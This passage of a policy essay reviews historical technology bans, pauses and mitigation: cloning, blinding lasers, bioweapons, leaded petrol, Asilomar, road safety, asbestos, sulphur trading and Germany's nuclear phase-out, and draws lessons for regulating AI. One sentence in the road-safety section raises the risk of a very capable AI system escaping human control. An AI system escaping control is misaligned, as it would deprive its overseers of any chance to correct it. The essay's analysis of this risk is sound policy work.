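The technical obstacles have since shrunk. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, notes that scientists first cloned human embryos in 2013 and that a Chinese team produced two cloned monkeys in 2018, but he knew of no attempt to produce a baby from a cloned human embryo. Claims of cloned babies were never credible. Clonaid, a company that belonged to a religious sect that believed aliens had commanded it to clone people, announced a birth in December 2002 and claimed 14 children by 2004, but let nobody test them.

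The law played a modest part in this. The United Nations spent four years trying to agree on a binding treaty and failed. According to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017), some countries feared that a ban on cloning babies alone would endorse the cloning of embryos for research, and others refused to give up that research. In 2005 the United Nations settled for a non-binding declaration, passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The Council of Europe has a binding protocol against cloning, but by 2017 only 23 of its 47 members had ratified it.

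The United States has no federal law against human cloning, though The New Atlantis' *Appendix* on state laws lists 17 states that forbid cloning to produce children. The Food and Drug Administration nonetheless claimed authority over the procedure and stopped work at a Clonaid laboratory in West Virginia, and Clonaid then moved to the Bahamas.

Sandberg attributes the cloning ban's success simply to very low demand. Greely finds it harder to explain, because there are still people who might want a clone, such as bereaved parents and vain billionaires, and scientists willing to break rules for fame. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became babies, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

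Cost and difficulty probably account for much of the gap. The monkey team used about 80 cloned embryos to get six pregnancies and two live births, and anyone repeating that with humans would need many egg donors and surrogate mothers. Karpf adds that a university team would have to deceive its ethics board, and that every member would risk their career. Researchers also lost the main respectable reason to work on the technique in 2006 and 2007, when Japanese and American teams learned to turn ordinary skin cells into stem cells. Researchers no longer needed cloned embryos to get matching tissue, so the new method helped the ban discourage human cloning.

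Some demand for human cloning remains. According to Futurism's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies*, MIT Technology Review reported in 2026 that the founder of R3 Bio had pitched investors on growing "brainless" human clones as replacement bodies. The company denies that it intends to create human clones.

### Blinding lasers and biological weapons

Armies wanted blinding lasers, though not very badly. By the early 1990s they used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, a Chinese manufacturer was advertising a portable one that could damage eyes, and the US Army was developing its own. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol that forbids laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and it took effect in July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross said this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that governments had banned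 a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle.

No inspectors enforce the protocol banning blinding laser weapons, and nobody has confirmed the use of a weapon that breaks it. Armies gave up little, since a soldier close enough to aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him. They can also still legally use dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily. In 2018 the US government complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen, which China denied. Such an injury is hard to classify because the ban depends on what the laser was designed to do.

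The prohibition on biological weapons is harder to judge because armies had already used them. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all developed germ weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969. It had nuclear weapons, and germs work poorly on the battlefield because they act slowly, drift with the wind and can infect the army that releases them. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975.

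The Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the treaty against chemical weapons, has no organisation to enforce it, and talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and outsiders argued about the cause until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified the convention, also produced anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War of 1991.

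The convention therefore failed to stop one of its most powerful members from building the weapons. Still, no army has used them on a large scale since 1975, and few countries seem to have tried to acquire them. Sandberg credits a strong taboo and broad political agreement, but he expects the risk to grow in the near term.

### Sandberg's conditions, tested

Looking over cases like these, Sandberg suggests that a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, or when its use is obvious. It also helps if few people want the technology and if one authority both makes the decision and enforces it. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many regulators or developers have a say. Applied to the four bans above, his conditions look like this:

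| Ban | Equipment | Demand | Who enforces it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Cheap and easy to hide | Very high | The federal government and 48 states | Large illegal market, then repeal |
| Cloning babies | A fertility laboratory and many donated eggs | Very low | Each country, some without any law | No credible violation |
| Blinding lasers | Portable | Low | Each member state | No confirmed use, but legal dazzlers |
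| Biological weapons | A laboratory that can pass for a civilian one | High in a few states | Each member state | One huge secret programme, no large-scale use |

The clearest difference between the alcohol ban and the other three is demand. All four technologies are fairly easy to hide and none of the bans has a single enforcer, so neither factor can explain why three of them did better. Nuclear weapons, which many governments have wanted, are a better test of whether large equipment matters. The basic principles leaked, but Sandberg notes that controls on raw materials, processes and key components were practical because enriching uranium takes a big industrial plant. He thinks political pressure did more than the law, even there. Nine countries have the weapons today, far fewer than could build them.

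American online gambling is some evidence that a single point of control matters. Many people want to gamble, and a website is cheap to run from abroad. In 2006 Congress barred American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, without targeting the gamblers themselves. Some people got around the law, but according to Sandberg it prevented the growth of a market aimed at Americans. So a ban on something popular can still work if everyone who supplies it depends on a few companies that obey the law.

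Central control helps a ban only if the authority in control wants the ban to hold. Otherwise, it can make cheating easier. The Soviet government ran every laboratory in the country, which let it break the Biological Weapons Convention on a vast scale for years without any researcher going public.

Biological weapons fit Sandberg's conditions worst, so the ban should have failed as alcohol prohibition did. The equipment is modest and easy to disguise as vaccine research, no international body checks compliance, and at least one superpower badly wanted the weapons. The ban may have succeeded partly because the number of possible violators matters as well as how much they want the technology. Only governments had much use for germ weapons, so persuading several dozen of them was enough, whereas the alcohol ban had to change the habits of millions. The taboo probably also reduced demand, in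 which case low demand was partly a result of the ban and cannot fully explain its success.

This is a general weakness in the conditions. Sandberg drew them informally from the same sort of cases one would use to check them, and it is much easier to judge the demand for a technology after a ban has succeeded or failed. In 2001, for example, Wired's writers thought the demand for cloning was obvious.

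Bans differ in how much failure they can tolerate. Sandberg concludes that none of the bans he reviewed was watertight. For alcohol that hardly matters, because a law that cuts drinking by a third prevents roughly a third of the harm. With a germ weapon that could cause a pandemic, one violator may be enough to cause disaster, and the Soviet Union ran a germ weapons programme despite the ban. People who want to prohibit superintelligence generally think that a single system could be catastrophic, so they need the stricter standard, which a ban that has "largely held" would not meet.

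Sandberg also observes that bans restrain research and business far more than they restrain the technology itself, because scientists work openly and need grants, and companies avoid lawsuits. Drug prohibition drastically reduced research into the effects of drugs, while illegal producers went on inventing cheaper ways to make fentanyl. When alcohol was banned, breweries closed and illegal stills opened. Training the most capable AI systems currently takes large companies and enormous data centres, so a ban could probably stop that work more easily than one would expect from the demand for AI. It would do much less to restrict models that anyone can already download and copy.

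### The leaded petrol pause of 1925

Two American moratoria of similar length turned out very differently.

Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey that made the lead additive, five of the 49 workers died and 35 others suffered severe poisoning, with tremors and hallucinations. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel. The federal Bureau of Mines announced almost at once that the exhaust did not endanger the public, but General Motors had paid for that research. In *A 'gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz (1985) found in government archives that the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, had a contract that let it veto what the Bureau published.

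The Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, called a conference for 20 May 1925. Ethyl's representative described the additive as an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would use leaded petrol before the public noticed. He thought manufacturers should have to prove such a substance harmless before selling it. Most of the public health experts present disagreed and wanted strong proof of harm before any ban. At the end of the conference, Ethyl suspended production and sales until the health questions were resolved, a task the Surgeon General gave to a committee of eminent scientists.

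The committee had orders to decide quickly. It examined 252 men in Ohio:

- 134 drivers, garage workers and filling-station attendants who worked with leaded petrol, the drivers for about two years
- 57 men in the same jobs who worked with unleaded petrol
- 61 men from two factories with serious exposure to lead dust

Seven months after the conference, the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its sale and use. The members warned that wider use might create very different conditions, and that even the slight storage of lead they had found in the men's bodies might eventually cause chronic disease. They urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. One member, C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, wanted the report to say explicitly that the committee had not been given enough time for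 a fuller study.

Sales resumed, and nobody carried out the independent research. Ethyl paid for the later studies instead, and its scientist Robert Kehoe reported no evidence of a hazard. According to *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005), about 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976, by which time the government had begun to phase lead out.

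There was some corruption. Emery Hayhurst, a respected Ohio health official, advised critics of leaded petrol while he was a consultant to Ethyl, and he wrote an unsigned editorial in the leading public health journal vouching for its safety. Rosner and Markowitz put more weight on the pressure that honest scientists felt not to disrupt the car industry. But even a committee free of that pressure could not have found the main harm in seven months. Most of the victims would be children who absorbed small amounts of lead over years, from far more cars than existed in 1925, but the committee studied adult men who had worked with the fuel for about two years at most.

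### Recombinant DNA: Asilomar and Cambridge

The gene-splicing moratorium began in July 1974 with a letter from eleven scientists led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. The letter was about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The scientists asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. Most other work in the field continued. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, to write safety guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

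About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975, seven months after the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments began. They agreed on containment rules that ended most of the pause and set stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Researchers could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory, but riskier ones required sealed rooms with filtered air. Many experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The halt remained on a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous germs. In 1976 the NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

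Scientists had written these rules largely for themselves, and some of their neighbours objected. When Harvard planned a new laboratory for the work in the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments and set up a review board with no experts in the field. Observer (2026) lists a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor among its members. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research with safeguards similar to the Asilomar ones.

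According to Observer's opinion piece, which recommends the same approach for AI, these clear rules made Cambridge a centre of biotechnology. But Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have drawn the companies there anyway, so the case supports only the claim that local regulation did not drive them away. No one can tell whether the Asilomar rules prevented a disaster, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared.

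### Why one pause produced rules and the other did not

Both pauses took about seven months to reach a decision, so length does not explain the difference. The scientists at Asilomar could work out in that time which precautions would keep an organism of uncertain risk inside a laboratory. The committee of 1925 had to say whether small doses of lead would harm people over decades, which it could have learned only by watching them for that long. When a pause can't answer the question that prompted it, the most useful thing it can produce is a rule for the period afterwards. For leaded petrol, that rule might have been a cap on sales, with an automatic review, while independent researchers tracked lead in people's blood. The committee did ask for the research, but it had already told Ethyl it could resume sales.

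The NIH also had more leverage than the 1925 committee. It paid for the research it regulated, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants, and it was still there to revise them years later. The committee had no budget of its own after it reported. Its proposal needed a vote in Congress, and the only organisation keen to pay for further studies was the one selling the additive. Geneticists also lost little by waiting, since they had no product on the market and could do other experiments in the meantime, whereas Ethyl was losing sales every week.

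A technology's makers need some reason to believe that a pause will end, or they will fight it from the start. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 ended in permanent closures, and companies that remember a case like that have good reason to treat any pause as a ban. A written test for restarting would reassure them and prevent the opposite problem of 1925, when work resumed because nobody had proved harm.

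The AI pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would have lasted nearly as long as either of these, and the waits in Amodei's proposed law would be shorter. A few months may be enough to find out whether a new model can help someone build a weapon, if outside testers have access from the first day. But a few months is far too short to reveal harms that build up slowly, as those from lead did, and a regulator worried about such harms would need the power and money to keep checking for them once the model is in use.

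## Mitigation: keeping the technology and reducing its harm

Governments have banned or paused few of the technologies that hurt people. Far more often they choose mitigation and revise the rules as they learn more. Whether this works depends a great deal on the kind of harm. Mitigation suits harms that are:

- local, so that they fall near the people who cause them, under a government that can make rules for both
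- visible, so that people notice them soon and can trace them to a cause
- divisible, so that a rule that works half the time prevents roughly half the harm
- reversible enough to learn from, so that a society can survive a mistake and correct it

Car crashes meet these conditions well. Mitigation has worked much less well for asbestos, whose dust kills people decades after they breathe it in, and for carbon dioxide, which warms every country no matter which one emits it.

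### The red flag and the speed limit

Britain regulated motor vehicles before anyone had built a practical car. The Locomotives Act of 1865, now known as the Red Flag Act, covered steam traction engines, heavy machines that contractors drove from farm to farm to plough fields. It limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards in front with a red flag, warn riders and help horses past the engine. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, seven years before Karl Benz built his first petrol car.

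The act is famous today because opponents of AI regulation cite it. A reply to one of them, the investor Marc Andreessen, on the academic blog Crooked Timber correctly points out that Parliament was concerned about traction engines and frightened horses. But the 1878 act still required someone to walk 20 yards ahead and kept the old speed limits, and both rules covered the first cars. In 1895, when French and German companies were already selling cars, a British motorist could legally go no faster than a brisk walk. England had at most a few dozen cars when Parliament lifted the rules in 1896, so the rules harmed few people, though they were presumably one reason there were so few cars.

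The act of 1896 let light vehicles travel at up to 14 miles an hour, and in 1903 Parliament raised the limit to 20. Drivers largely ignored it. In 1930 the transport minister, Herbert Morrison, persuaded Parliament to abolish it for cars. According to *To the Limit*, a history of the speed limit, he argued that any limit would suggest to drivers that the speed was safe, when even 10 miles an hour could be dangerous.

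Road deaths then fell, from 7,305 in 1930 to 6,691 in 1931. In 1934 an MP cited the drop as a sign that speed limits were useless. A junior transport minister replied that 1930 had been a very bad year, with 9% more deaths than 1929, according to Hansard (1934), the record of parliamentary debates. By his figures, deaths in 1931 had merely returned to their 1929 level. Grace's Guide's *Leslie Hore-Belisha* reports that deaths climbed to a record 7,343 in 1934, and that pedestrians made up half of all casualties that year. Hore-Belisha, the new transport minister, called this "mass murder".

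Abolishing the limit probably changed little, because drivers already ignored it. Crooked Timber presents the 1934 total as the result of abolition, but it was only 38 deaths higher than in 1930, when the limit was still in force.

The next limit, 30 miles an hour in built-up areas from 1935, mattered more because the police enforced it. They used unmarked cars and issued more than 75,000 speeding fines in the first calendar year, and deaths fell by more than 10%. Hore-Belisha announced that casualties had dropped from 99 to 87 for every 1,000 vehicles, according to a news report in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past (1936). He thought this was conclusive proof that controlling speed was wise, but he had also introduced driving tests and new pedestrian crossings at about the same time, which could have contributed to the drop.

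### Deaths per mile, then and now

Britain has counted its traffic only since 1949, so nobody knows exactly how many people died per mile driven in 1934. In 1934 the country had about a tenth as many cars as today and four times as many road deaths, according to the BBC's *How did the UK get the 30mph limit?*, so deaths per car have fallen by about 97%. American estimates of distance driven go back to 1900. The table uses figures from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

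| Year | Deaths on US roads | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 1,174 | 2.6 | 45.3 |
| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 | 24.1 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.5 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.2 |

At the 1921 death rate, American traffic would have killed nearly 800,000 people in 2024. The federal road safety agency estimates that the rate fell again in 2025, to 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles (NHTSA, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic*, 2026).

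Federal regulation explains only part of the fall in US road deaths per mile. Congress did not give the government power to set safety standards for new cars until 1966. The death rate had already fallen by about four-fifths between 1921 and 1961, thanks to better roads, more experienced drivers, and state and city measures such as traffic lights and driving licences. It then rose for several years before the 1966 law, and has fallen by another four-fifths since.

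The effects of some later measures are easier to isolate. In 1970 the Australian state of Victoria made drivers and passengers wear seat belts, which cut deaths by 13% in a year, by Crooked Timber's account. Other governments could then copy the rule. Motorways also helped, by keeping fast traffic away from pedestrians and oncoming cars. In Britain they are about four times safer per mile driven than urban roads, according to Our World in Data.

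British road deaths reached a peacetime peak of almost 8,000 in 1966, according to the Department for Transport, and fell to 1,538 in 2025, according to TRL (2026), a transport research company. The 2025 figure is 0.45 deaths per 100 million miles, based on the 342.6 billion miles in the Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2025* (2026). The American rate is more than twice as high, so even after a century of improvement the United States could prevent many more deaths with existing methods. British progress has not been steady, and the number of people killed or seriously injured rose by 4% in 2025.

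Engineers could learn from car crashes because they happened one at a time. When a dangerous junction killed a few people, the town could learn from the police reports what to change. But about 4 million people died on American roads between 1900 and 2024 while this learning went on. Studying crashes also did nothing about the lead in car exhaust, because the lead did its harm without causing crashes.

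Many harms from AI, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot or a fault in driving software, resemble car crashes, and the car is an encouraging precedent for reducing them. The car's history is a poor guide to the danger that a very capable system escapes human control, because people might get no chance to learn from the first failure.

### Asbestos: a century of warnings

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that resists fire and heat. Mining of the most common type, white asbestos (chrysotile), began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were making more than 100 products from it. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, describes what followed. It is a chapter in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 European Environment Agency report on hazards that governments were slow to act on.

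The first warning came in 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported injuries to asbestos workers' lungs and noted that the dust looked sharp, jagged and glass-like under a microscope. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, treated a 33-year-old who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man told him that ten people had worked in his room when he started and that the other nine were dead. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now took more care over dust. Nobody checked what the patient had said, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

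In 1930 two government inspectors published the first health study of asbestos workers. A quarter of the 363 they examined had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as did two-thirds of those who had worked for 20 years or more. These figures were probably too low, since the study didn't include anyone who had left because of illness.

Britain responded in 1931 with the world's first rules on asbestos dust, along with medical checks and compensation. This mitigation failed partly because the government brought only two prosecutions under the rules between 1931 and 1968. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process, so they did not protect people who used the products. Builders sawing asbestos boards did not have the extractor fans that a factory could install, and later studies found that insulation workers were at greater risk than the people who made the insulation.

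The long delay between exposure and disease made the failure hard to see. Lung cancer from asbestos usually takes 20–25 years to appear, so if a factory halved its dust in 1931, doctors could not tell whether the new level was safe until the 1950s. By then the factory would have reduced its dust again. Its managers could blame any cancers on past conditions and say that present conditions were fine, and nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 years. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

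The epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with at least 20 years' exposure at a Rochdale asbestos factory had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the result, but he published it in 1955. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that was normally very rare. All but two of the patients had been near asbestos, some only as children playing on waste dumps. A few months' exposure could be enough to cause the cancer, which appeared about 40 years later on average. But the dust limit that Britain introduced in 1969 took no account of cancer. The cancer researcher Julian Peto later calculated that even at that limit, one worker in ten would get asbestosis.

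Asbestos had real benefits as insulation for boilers and theatres and in brakes that saved lives. In 1967 The Lancet, a leading medical journal, argued that asbestos should not be outlawed because it could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. The journal badly underestimated the deaths from asbestos and gave little evidence that it had no substitutes. Some American oil refineries had used mineral wool as insulation since the 1940s, and by the 1970s most uses of asbestos had a substitute.

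France banned asbestos in 1997, and Britain and the European Union followed within two years. Canada, a major exporter, complained to the World Trade Organization, where judges had to decide whether "controlled use" would have protected people as well as a ban. In 2001 they upheld the French ban, because nobody had shown that controlled use worked, and it would have left builders and mechanics at significant risk.

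In 2001 Gee and Greenberg expected asbestos to kill between 250,000 and 400,000 people in the European Union over the following 35 years. The World Health Organization now attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos at work. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993 and expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. One Dutch estimate suggests that a ban in 1965, after most experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have saved about 34,000 of them. The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace, which campaigns against such hazards, but a large difference is plausible because the disease appears long after exposure.

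A former director of Johns Manville, once the world's largest asbestos company, thought that honest warnings and a rigorous dust programme could have saved both the workers and the product. That may be true of the factories, but it is much less likely for the millions of people who cut, drilled or lived near asbestos, because nobody could have inspected all the places where they were exposed. Inspecting every copy of an AI model that anyone can download and modify would be just as hard.

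### The American ban that took 35 years

The United States tried to ban asbestos before Europe did. In 1989 the EPA issued a rule that would have ended nearly all uses in stages. Two years later a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck most of it down. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the agency to choose the least burdensome measure that gave enough protection, and the judges found that it had not properly considered milder ones. Mitigation was therefore the default, and the agency had to show that milder measures would fail before imposing a ban. The judges also thought the benefits too small for certain products, where the ban would cost $200–300 million and save about seven lives.

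Companies gave up most uses anyway, largely because sick workers sued them. American asbestos consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s. Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type that companies still imported. The ban works as a phase-out, giving some chlorine makers up to twelve years to replace their asbestos filters.

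The Trump administration planned to reconsider the asbestos rule but dropped the idea, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*. Chemical companies' associations challenged the rule in court for going too far, while a union and health groups complained that it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. Judge Engelhardt wrote that none of the challengers had standing, the right to sue, which requires proof of a specific injury (*Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026).

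The rule therefore remains in force, and it is the first asbestos ban under the 1976 law to survive a challenge in an appeals court, according to the lawyer Gelman's *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026). But the judges did not decide whether the rule is lawful. Two months earlier, the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. That decision could disrupt chemical regulation as much as the 1991 asbestos ruling did, according to the National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*. The 2024 rule does not cover asbestos already in older buildings, so workers who repair or demolish them will keep encountering it for decades.

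### Sulphur: cutting acid rain at a measured cost

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into sulphuric acid in the air and falls as acid rain. In the United States, an earlier attempt at mitigation had made acid rain worse. To meet limits on ground-level pollution in the 1970s, electricity companies built more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high. The air near the plants became cleaner, but the sulphur came down tens or hundreds of miles away.

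The remedy was a trading scheme that Congress created in 1990. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reviews its results. The government gave power plants a fixed number of allowances, each permitting one ton of sulphur dioxide emissions. Plants could trade or save these, as refineries had done with lead credits. The first phase, from 1995, covered the 263 dirtiest generating units. From 2000 the scheme covered about 3,200 units, with allowances for a total of 8.95 million tons a year, half of what power plants had emitted in 1980.

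The sulphur scheme limited total emissions, whereas the lead rules limited only the average amount of lead in each gallon. Between 1990 and 2004, emissions from power plants fell by 36% even though the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal. Plants measured their emissions continuously and paid $2,000 for each excess ton, and nearly all complied. There is no comparable way to measure the risk that an AI model poses, so a regulator would have much more trouble capping it.

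Plants had two main ways to comply. They could install a scrubber, which sprays the exhaust gas with a mixture of water and powdered limestone. The limestone reacts with the sulphur dioxide to form a solid, often gypsum, which companies can sell for plasterboard. Plants could also buy coal with less sulphur, much of which came from Wyoming and Montana. This coal had become affordable in the East because the government had freed railways to set their own prices around 1980, so the scheme's low cost was partly luck.

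Schmalensee and Stavins estimate that the scheme cost $0.5–2 billion a year and produced benefits worth $59–116 billion a year. It cost 15–90% less than rules telling each plant what to do would have, depending on the rules used for comparison. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists had expected. More than 95% of the benefits came from reducing the fine particles that sulphur dioxide forms, which damage people's lungs and hearts. Congress had hardly considered this effect, but it saved many lives. The size of the benefits depends on disputed estimates of how deadly the particles are, but even the lowest figure is far above the cost.

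The cap was probably too loose. Emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons by 2010, partly because the government had tried to impose stricter limits, but the 1990 scheme itself had no way to lower the cap when cutting pollution turned out to be cheap. The Montreal Protocol, with its regular reviews and quick adjustments, was better able to tighten its limits in that situation.

### Why scrubbers did not solve the carbon problem

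A coal plant can capture carbon dioxide with equipment much like a scrubber. The exhaust passes through a liquid that absorbs the carbon dioxide, and heating the liquid releases the gas. The plant then compresses the gas and pipes it to a site for injection deep underground. Engineers have known how to do this for decades, but very few power stations do it.

The main difficulty is quantity. Sulphur is an impurity in coal, while carbon is the fuel itself. Burning a tonne of coal that is 2% sulphur and 65% carbon produces about 40 kilograms of sulphur dioxide and 2,400 kilograms of carbon dioxide, 60 times as much. Capturing most of that carbon dioxide can use a fifth or more of the energy the plant produces, whereas a scrubber uses a few per cent at most. The plant also can't switch to low-carbon coal, because coal with little carbon would give little heat. The nearest equivalent is to switch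 to gas.

The captured carbon dioxide is also worth little, and somebody has to keep it underground permanently. The main buyers are oil companies, which pump it into old wells to push out more oil. Petra Nova, a capture plant at a coal power station in Texas, sold its carbon dioxide this way, shut down in 2020 when the oil price collapsed, and did not restart until 2023. In the mid-2020s, the world's capture projects, most of them at gas-processing plants and factories, could handle very roughly 50 million tonnes a year, while fossil fuels released more than 700 times as much.

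Cutting carbon dioxide is also politically harder than cutting sulphur. Most of the benefit of cutting American sulphur emissions went to Americans, who breathed cleaner air within a few years. A country that pays to cut carbon dioxide gets only a small part of the benefit.

Emissions trading has worked much better for carbon dioxide than scrubbing has. The European Union adopted a carbon trading scheme in 2003, and by 2024 emissions from the power stations and factories in it were about half their 2005 level. They fell mostly because electricity companies replaced coal with wind, solar and gas. Scrubbing carbon dioxide from exhaust contributed very little.

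## The costs of restraint: nuclear power, DDT and golden rice

While the European Union's carbon price was pushing coal out of power stations, Germany was closing nuclear reactors, which emit almost no smoke or carbon dioxide, and replacing part of their output by burning more coal. Economists estimate that the extra smoke killed several hundred people a year, though the individual victims can't be identified.

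Restraining a useful technology often causes harms like this, which are easy to miss. Someone who develops mesothelioma can often work out where they breathed in asbestos, and can sue, but someone who dies of heart disease a little early because a distant power station burned more coal cannot know this. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money for an operation to save a small girl they have read about, but few care much when a cut in hospital funding causes a barely noticeable rise in preventable deaths.

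The people a withheld technology would have helped usually appear only in statistics. If slowing AI delayed a new medicine by two years, the deaths in the meantime would look like ordinary deaths from the disease. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving something harmful than delaying something useful.

### How Germany gave up nuclear power

Germany had planned since 2002 to phase out nuclear power, but in 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors, which supplied more than a fifth of its electricity, by 12 years on average. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three days later Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on the extension, and the authorities ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down during a safety review. An eighth was already out of service.

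None of the eight reactors ever restarted. In May 2011 the government's reactor safety commission found that German plants had better protection against flooding and power failure than Fukushima. An ethics commission nevertheless recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade, and at the end of June parliament voted to close the other nine reactors in stages by 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine led the government to keep the last three open a few months longer, until 15 April 2023. The government also agreed to pay the reactors' owners about €2.4 billion in compensation.

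### What replaced the reactors

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimated what would have happened had the reactors stayed open. They trained a machine-learning algorithm on hourly records of German power plants from 2010 to 2019, together with data on demand, weather and fuel prices, to predict how much electricity each plant generates at a given level of net demand. Net demand is total demand minus the output of renewable and nuclear power. Plants that are cheap to run usually start first, so higher net demand brings more expensive plants into use. Adding back the closed reactors' output lowers net demand, and the algorithm predicts which coal and gas plants would then have run less.

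The predictions were fairly rough for a single plant in a single hour. Over a whole year they explained about 96% of the variation in how hard plants ran, which is good enough for estimating yearly totals. An earlier version of the work, which Jarvis (2020), in *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation*, sets out in detail, gives these average changes from March 2011 to the end of 2019:

| Source | Change in yearly output (terawatt-hours) |
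|---|---|
| Nuclear | −56.4 |
| Hard coal | +17.1 |
| Wind and solar | +15.0 |
| Net imports | +14.0 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | +6.4 |
| Gas | +6.4 |
| Oil | +1.8 |

The rise in net imports was mostly electricity that Germany would otherwise have exported. Jarvis assumed that the phase-out had added 30 terawatt-hours a year of wind and solar power by 2020, because after Fukushima the government raised its renewable electricity target for that year from 30% to 35%.

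Jarvis estimates that phasing out nuclear power cost Germany about €3 billion a year. Generating and importing electricity cost €1.2 billion more. Air pollution caused about 700 more deaths a year, valued at €1.8 billion, and illness valued at €0.1 billion. Hard coal caused roughly three-quarters of the deaths. The phase-out also saved about €0.2 billion a year on nuclear waste and the risk of accidents.

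### How far to trust the estimate

The cost estimates changed considerably between versions. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's first version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), put the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from about 1,100 deaths a year. That implies a value of at least $7.6 million for preventing one death, whereas Jarvis's thesis used €2.56 million, so part of the drop from the 2019 estimate comes from valuing a life differently, not from a change in the estimated harm from the smoke. The published article gives a range of €3–8 billion a year.

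The number of deaths is also uncertain. Jarvis reached 700 by multiplying each plant's extra output by its reported emissions and applying published estimates of the harm. As a check, he compared the output of coal and oil plants with readings from nearby air-quality monitors and got about 370 deaths a year. He prefers the higher figure because the method behind it covers more pollutants and tracks them over longer distances. Neither figure includes deaths in neighbouring countries whose plants ran harder to supply Germany.

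Renuart and Li (2023), in *Environmental Impact of 2011 Germany's Nuclear Shutdown*, also found dirtier air, using a different method. They compared Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of countries that had not closed reactors in 2011 and whose emissions had followed Germany's closely until 2010. In the five years after the closures, nitrogen oxides from energy supply rose by 3% in Germany but fell by 13% in the synthetic Germany. I trust the direction of this result more than its size, because the synthetic Germany for nitrogen oxides was nearly 90% Sweden, which burns hardly any coal for electricity.

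Climate damage could raise the cost further. Jarvis estimates that the closures added 22.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, worth about €1.1 billion at €50 a tonne, but he leaves this out of his total. The European Union caps emissions from power stations, so extra German emissions should force cuts elsewhere. But the cap was loose for most of the decade, and the EU later cancelled many unused allowances. Burning more coal in Germany left fewer allowances to cancel, so some of the extra carbon dioxide probably added to the EU's total emissions.

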